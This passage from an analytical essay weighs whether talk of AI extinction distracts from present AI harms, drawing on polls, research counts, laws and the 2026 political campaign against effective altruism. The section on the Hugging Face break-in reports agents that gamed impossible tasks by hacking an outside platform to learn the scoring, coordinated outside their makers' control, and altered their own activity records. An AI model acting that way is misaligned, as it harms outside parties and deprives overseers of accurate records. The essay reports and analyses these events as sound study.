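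The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not make people less inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first study and hardly changed in the third. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

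One result fits the distraction claim. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger June study, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. A small effect is still possible, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large one.

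Hoes stated the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that she called the existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and observes that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

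The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't show the effect of reading such stories every week for three years. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, while an editor with one front page has to choose between stories. The critics worry most about ministers, grantmakers and research managers, who may respond differently from online survey participants.

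Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Some 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two polls, so a frightening story about rogue AI did not make people noticeably less worried about everyday harm.

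Worry about jobs has grown. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) reports that 79 per cent expect it to reduce the number of American jobs.

Fear of extinction has grown too, but mainly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Liberals are also the Americans most likely to care about discrimination by algorithms. If one concern displaces the other, the effect should appear among liberals, and a pollster could test this by asking the same people about both every year.

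These trends can't rule out displacement, since worry about jobs might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. They also depend on how the survey questions are worded. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports responses to a more general question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year of the pause letter, and was 52 per cent again in 2026. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so the letter may have had little to do with the rise.

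Many people who expect a catastrophe don't treat it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction has not come to dominate public opinion, and campaigners who rely on it may be wasting their effort.

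### Research, money and news

The authors of *Whose Safety?* contend that AI safety has come to overshadow AI ethics, partly through political and monetary influence. Their count of papers from ten leading conferences shows how quickly safety has grown:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
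| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, even though the number of ethics papers had nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers had risen slightly. Papers on race kept pace with the rest of ethics research. Safety and ethics together went from about 5 per cent of accepted papers to about 12 per cent, so the share they gained came from the rest of machine learning. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety groups had not been hiring, but these figures give no evidence of that.

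There is a stronger case that safety researchers neglect present harms in their own work. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Some methods of making chatbots less offensive harm speakers of African American English, for instance because a filter wrongly flags their dialect as abuse. These findings concern safety measures, but researchers have published them at several conferences as ethics papers, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

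The same count is evidence against the view that fear of extinction dominates this research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters are about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Much of that work could also help people who care about present harms.

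There is less evidence about funding. *Attention on existential risk from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) found that AI ethics organisations were still getting funded and that public interest in their subjects had held steady or grown. It predates Coefficient Giving's largest funding increases. The Humanity AI pledge has since brought AI ethics new money, though much less than AI safety receives.

A critic who claims that AI safety took money from AI ethics would also have to show where the money would otherwise have gone. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never worried about AI, they would probably have given more to their other causes, such as malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. Their AI grants therefore more likely reduced funding for those causes than for research on biased algorithms. Displacement is more plausible inside a company, where one executive sets both budgets. The cuts Lazar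 and Nelson criticised, to teams working on present harms, may be an example, but they could also have been ordinary cost-saving, and companies rarely publish budgets detailed enough to tell.

The effect on news coverage is the hardest to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often resembles the existential-risk narrative. But headlines about extinction may have replaced stories about new phones rather than stories about present harms, such as faulty welfare algorithms. A better test would be to count stories about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions in the same newspapers for several years before and after the pause letter.

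### What the laws cover

Lawmakers have limited time, so displacement should be easier to find in legislation. *Whose Safety?* cites two American state laws as signs that governments now prioritize catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with such risks and to report serious safety incidents. The same year, New York passed the RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models.

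California's record over two years is more mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his objections was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems, which he said could be just as disruptive. In 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, he signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots, especially children, and vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated decisions about workers. A critic could cite that veto as evidence of displacement, but Newsom said the bill was too broad, and employers had lobbied against it.

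Other governments have also continued to regulate present harms. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It has separate rules for the most capable general models. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, it cited missing technical standards and the burden on business, not extinction.

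The clearest example of a government narrowing its attention is the British AI Security Institute's decision not to work on bias. Given the reasons ministers offered, security officials may have displaced this work more than philosophers did, though the difference may not matter to someone turned down for a job by a biased system.

*Whose Safety?* argues that laws such as SB 53, which rely on the safety frameworks AI companies publish, could turn a private decision about which harms count into public policy. Most of these frameworks commit a company to extra precautions if a model becomes too capable of helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or of escaping human control. Few describe what happens if a model treats black users worse than white ones. Company staff also wrote the frameworks without public deliberation or consultation with the communities affected.

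This is a good argument, and the remedy seems practical. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Other companies could add similar rules and keep their rules about weapons. They might, for example, hold back a hiring model that rejected black applicants much more often than white applicants with equivalent CVs. Companies may also leave discrimination out because other laws and internal policies already cover it, though that helps only if somebody enforces them.

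### Does one concern override the other?

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), makes a more philosophical case that talk of extinction displaces present harms. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks exist and that future people matter. But they object that in longtermist calculations the number of future people outweighs any harm to the living, so a government could dismiss a violation of someone's rights as trivial. They conclude that the two perspectives will stay at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

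Critics who say that talk of extinction displaces present harms are right about strong longtermism. The physicist Max Tegmark took a similar view in a 2023 interview quoted in *Whose Safety?*. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, these other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it justifies neglecting surveillance now only if extinction is very likely and the effort spent on surveillance would otherwise have helped prevent it. Shulman and Thornley's case for AI safety does not imply that present harms should be neglected, because it weighs deaths from AI against other deaths in the ordinary way.

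Loi and colleagues also argue in their position paper that longtermists may neglect some dangers that matter by their own standards. Human rights abuses can weaken a democracy, which may then be unable to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to stop a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but say that longtermists pay it less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that showing how common such biases are would take empirical research.

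They also suspect that companies like to discuss superintelligence because it doesn't threaten their profits. Profits are safe if the technology stays under control, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to care about them. The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this well. A law about extinction can be expensive for them even if talking about it isn't, and Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, spent heavily against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act.

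Loi and colleagues worry that people will ask how to align superintelligence instead of whether anyone should build it. Some in the industry talk as if superintelligence were inevitable, but most Americans seem unconvinced. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. MIRI, which talks about extinction more than almost anyone, wants a worldwide halt.

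Swoboda and colleagues, most of them academic philosophers, reply to the distraction argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. They take the argument to claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

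Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear than a deliberate effort by companies to frighten people. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but tobacco and oil executives also had a lot of influence over policy in their industries, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues add that deliberately frightening people would be risky for a company, because frightened voters may demand immediate regulation.

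They also argue that attention isn't always fixed, since a person who starts to worry about catastrophe may look more closely at AI in general. But they concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer might spend time removing biased material from a model's training data to reduce present harm, while a colleague worried about loss of control thinks that time would be better spent on something else.

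Their reply is convincing against the claim that companies invented the fear of extinction as a diversion. It is weaker against the simpler complaint about budgets, which is not among the four effects. A lack of proof that distraction happened also does not rule it out, and much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before safety overtook ethics at the big conferences.

Another reply, *Big bang, low bar*, responds to the *Nature* editorial and accepts that the danger is uncertain. Its title comes from the risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. This is why homeowners insure against fire. The rule justifies spending something on preventing extinction, but it doesn't determine how much, so it can't settle a dispute over a particular budget.

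### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these arguments assume that people can tell a speculative harm from a present one. That became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company's platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening.

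OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised it was outside their assigned task and joined in regardless. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also altered parts of their own activity records, though only on a small scale.

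A large group of AI systems got out of their makers' control for several days and attacked an outside company. That is a present harm by any ordinary definition, and a government can respond to it without any view about posthumans or the far future. Critics had for years treated such a loss of control as a hypothetical future problem. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The destruction of humanity is still speculative, since the systems were trying to get a test score and showed no sign of trying to harm people.

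The incident also weakens the complaint that money spent on speculative dangers is wasted. METR and Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators, had studied dangerous AI behaviour for years with help from the network's donors, and already had people who knew what to look for when the incident happened.

A break-in at a technology company does much less to answer *Whose Safety?*, because it is not evidence about whether hiring software discriminates. The publicity could also draw still more researchers towards rogue agents. But an actual event would be at least partly responsible for that shift, so it would be harder to blame transhumanists or their donors. Critics who object to how concern is divided will need to argue about the size of each harm instead of calling one of them imaginary.

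The way the investigation was run supports AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability. OpenAI invited the investigators in, whereas a public investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes, and that it took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that, in some decisions about editing and redaction, it considered the risk that other companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

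## The American government's campaign against effective altruism

The break-in at Hugging Face also changed the politics of AI. About two months later, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, and the Trump administration was blaming effective altruism, a philosophical movement that most Americans had never heard of. Some of the administration's accusations resembled ones academics had made for years, but officials drew almost the opposite conclusion.

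### Sacks and Hegseth

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. By November he was attacking what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy had funded a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, and he blamed the gap on "propaganda money". Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

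Open Philanthropy spent heavily on AI risk, but the poll can't show that its money made Americans pessimistic about AI, because the United States and China also differ in their politics, press and recent economic history. Sacks would have a better case if people in other rich democracies, where the foundation spent much less, were as optimistic about AI as the Chinese.

Sacks also accuses companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture. Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Sacks has argued for several years that these companies talk about safety so that new rules will hurt their competitors. Sacks thinks the final aim is "Global AI Governance", which he calls a power grab by bureaucrats and "globalist institutions". Thiel has a similar fear. A company can profit from rules that its rivals find harder to obey, but California's SB 53 puts its main duties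 on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic more than a start-up. To show capture, Sacks would have to name a rule that burdens start-ups more than Anthropic and show that Anthropic obtained it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth brought effective altruism into a contract dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. Futrelle writes that Hegseth dismissed the philosophy as "defective altruism" earlier in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes his complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Any supplier might refuse such terms because of legal liability or staff objections, so the refusal is weak evidence of Anthropic's philosophy.

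### September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reports that more than a hundred million people read Coxon's post within a day. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but says that Coxon belonged to a network of effective altruists and "doomers" before he worked at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this network helped him stage his exit for the media. Even if so, Coxon's description of the companies may be accurate. The accusation is also awkward for Gebru and Torres, because Goertzel leads a transhumanist association and belongs to the same bundle of ideologies as the people he accuses.

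Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the responses in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed, though he later explained that he meant slower progress, not a halt.

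Sacks told them to go ahead, since they were building the technology and did not need anyone's permission. If they demanded regulation first, he wrote, people would know it was another attempt at regulatory capture, or "an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance similarly said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking the government for rules.

This is a reasonable challenge to companies that say their products may be dangerous. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is a common reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone. Sacks's position is also hard to reconcile with his warning that regulation would handicap America against foreign competitors. If slower development would let China catch up, it would do so whether the slowdown was voluntary or required by law.

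Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with posts that called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and said that a "SICK conspiracy" was behind efforts to limit the technology (Altoona Mirror, *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'*, 2026). He told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also described himself as the "Hoax Buster" and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Futrelle suggests that Trump had a financial motive, because Amodei's essay had sent chip stocks down and Trump dislikes a falling stock market.

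Around the same time, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

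On 17 September Semafor published Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026), which describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The "Americanism" post came from @DoWCTO, an account named for the department's chief technology officer. At least part of the campaign therefore came from a government department, not just from Trump's supporters online. Two days after Gold's article, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and announced an "AI Force".

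### The memo

The following week a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

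The adviser argues that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who "built" the movement's network. It calls the ties around Anthropic, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly connect Dario Amodei to them.

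The memo exaggerates the Amodeis' part in building effective altruism, which began with Ord and MacAskill at Oxford. Still, AFP reported in eNCA that people consider Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days. Curi and Caputo describe Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky once led, as "a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety", but it also funded work on malaria and farm animals.

Both Amodeis reject the label "effective altruist". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario has said in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic gives Claude, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". But Scribner cites a *Time* article that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

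An executive can decline to call herself an effective altruist while her company hires people from the movement and takes its supporters' money. The denials are a fair answer to anyone who calls the Amodeis members, but they don't refute the claim that Anthropic has been close to the movement, which the record supports. OpenAI has also had ties to the movement. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017.

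There is also some truth in the phrase "AI-doom pipeline". When Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, it was setting up a team, which he later led, to examine hypotheses that someone summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Donors' choices about whom to pay help explain why people worried about AI hold many of the jobs, but those choices are no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

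The line about foreigners and shrimp misstates the philosophy. Effective altruists who weigh everyone's interests impartially think a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, not more. They often give abroad because the same money saves more lives there, and some give to help shrimp because so many suffer on farms. A woman who donates a tenth of her salary to prevent malaria overseas is not telling Congress how to spend taxes, so her giving doesn't conflict with most people's view that a government owes more to its own citizens than to strangers.

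The adviser's claim about hypothetical people is better supported, at least as a description of strong longtermists. Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, base their case for AI safety mostly on the interests of Americans who are already alive. The phrase "over Americans" is misleading about machine minds, even when applied to Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with digital minds, which they meant to leave humans far richer than today.

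### How it differs from the academic critique

Officials and academic critics both describe a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group with too much influence over AI policy. Both suspect companies of profiting from fear. Loi and colleagues object that longtermism gives future people more weight than the living, and the memo makes a similar objection. Officials and academics notice different things about the group's members, however. Academics tend to point out that most are white men, while Forlini observes that a mostly left-leaning membership makes the group an easy target for Trump.

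The critics disagree most about what should happen next. The administration wants AI to develop faster, with as little regulation as possible. Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI, while Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to accept. Trump did not tell reporters or his followers how the public might do that. He considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Voters elected him, but liberal democracy also requires officials to give reasons and accept limits from courts and legislators, and his personal assurance provides neither.

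Their complaints about neglect also differ. The memo's author thinks effective altruists care too little about American families, while Silva and Oduro think safety researchers care too little about racism. A donor who moved her money from malaria nets to a church in Ohio might please the memo's author, but she wouldn't address Silva and Oduro's complaint.

Criticism from the Pentagon also has consequences that criticism in a journal article doesn't, because the government buys AI, writes export rules and pays for research. A scientist who hopes for a federal grant may avoid a movement that a senior defense official has called "dangerous", much as some of Cremer's colleagues feared offending Open Philanthropy. Officials are entitled to argue against a philosophy, but denying people jobs or contracts for believing it would violate their rights.

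Neither critique settles whether advanced AI is dangerous. In the same week as Trump's posts, Dan Selsam, who works on the capabilities of OpenAI's models, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers can no longer reliably evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. Researchers can investigate that claim by experiment. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a problem regardless of how wealthy AI safety's donors are or what they believe.

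### Critics on the left

Several writers on the left attacked effective altruism during the same months without siding with Trump. In *The Nation*, Futrelle calls the administration's account of the movement a conspiracy theory and ridicules Breitbart's talk of "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires. But he also thinks the movement began as a way to improve charity and has become much stranger, with excesses far worse than its pessimism about AI.

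In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. That may describe Sam Bankman-Fried, but Sacks, Thiel and Andreessen belong to the same elite and are among the movement's fiercest opponents. Gyauch-Lewis also says that the Department of War started the conflict "seemingly unprompted", but Sacks had been making the same case for years, and the post followed Amodei's essay by only a few days.

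In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, the British journalist d'Ancona (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint to Trump, whose allies think Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI. D'Ancona accuses the company of making pious claims about preventing an AI apocalypse while its share sale and the speed of development bring one nearer.

### The movement's reply

Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson, so nobody could answer the memo for the whole movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was a good thing, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism blamed part of the hostility on misunderstanding, saying, "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes." He wanted the movement to respond by becoming more open, because people were now curious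 about it. He cited attendance at its New York conference in October as a sign of recovery from the FTX scandal.

Better explanations should help with the charge about shrimp, where the memo is unfair. They will help less with complaints about power, because people may understand the movement and still object to its influence. Hoeijmakers himself said the movement had grown large enough to be "really influencing the world".

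Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the conference, defended that influence. He at first found the movement's interest in AI off-putting but now thinks he was wrong. He said nobody would take AI safety very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. That is probably too strong, given the warnings from Turing, Wiener and Russell and the effect of ChatGPT. Sacks holds nearly the same view of the movement's influence, but Brandes is grateful for it.

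### Did the campaign work?

Forlini says that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Politico published that poll on 16 September, two days after Trump's first posts. The campaign had had little time to change people's minds, so the figure is better evidence of the public opinion Trump faced than of his effect on it.

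Many of Trump's own voters were already worried about AI. Hashim and colleagues report that 17 per cent of them thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". Stan's *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026) puts Republican opposition to data centres at 47 per cent in that week's polling, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such opposition is a Democratic hoax. Hashim and colleagues conclude that Trump's position is bad politics, though they concede that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

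Some conservatives had attributed this worry about AI to infiltration by effective altruists. In May the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter whose group Humans First wants careful regulation of AI, might be the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists launched. Organisers with a background in effective altruism may well have helped such a group. They are much less likely to have persuaded nearly half of all Republicans to oppose data centres, which people can dislike for their noise or their effect on electricity bills.

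The other side has also paid for persuasion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, found that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money over more than a year to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment, but one that did named the industry group Build American AI. If "propaganda money" can shift public opinion, as Sacks believes, this money could also have shifted it toward his views.

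No published poll isolates the effect of the government's campaign. In the same weeks, Americans also heard Coxon's warning, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown and Barack Obama's remark that AI's potential impact was "not overhyped". A researcher could show the Department of War's post to a random half of a large sample, then ask everyone in the sample about AI risk and effective altruism. That would at least show whether the post discredits the movement, and whether people who come to dislike effective altruists also stop worrying about AI.
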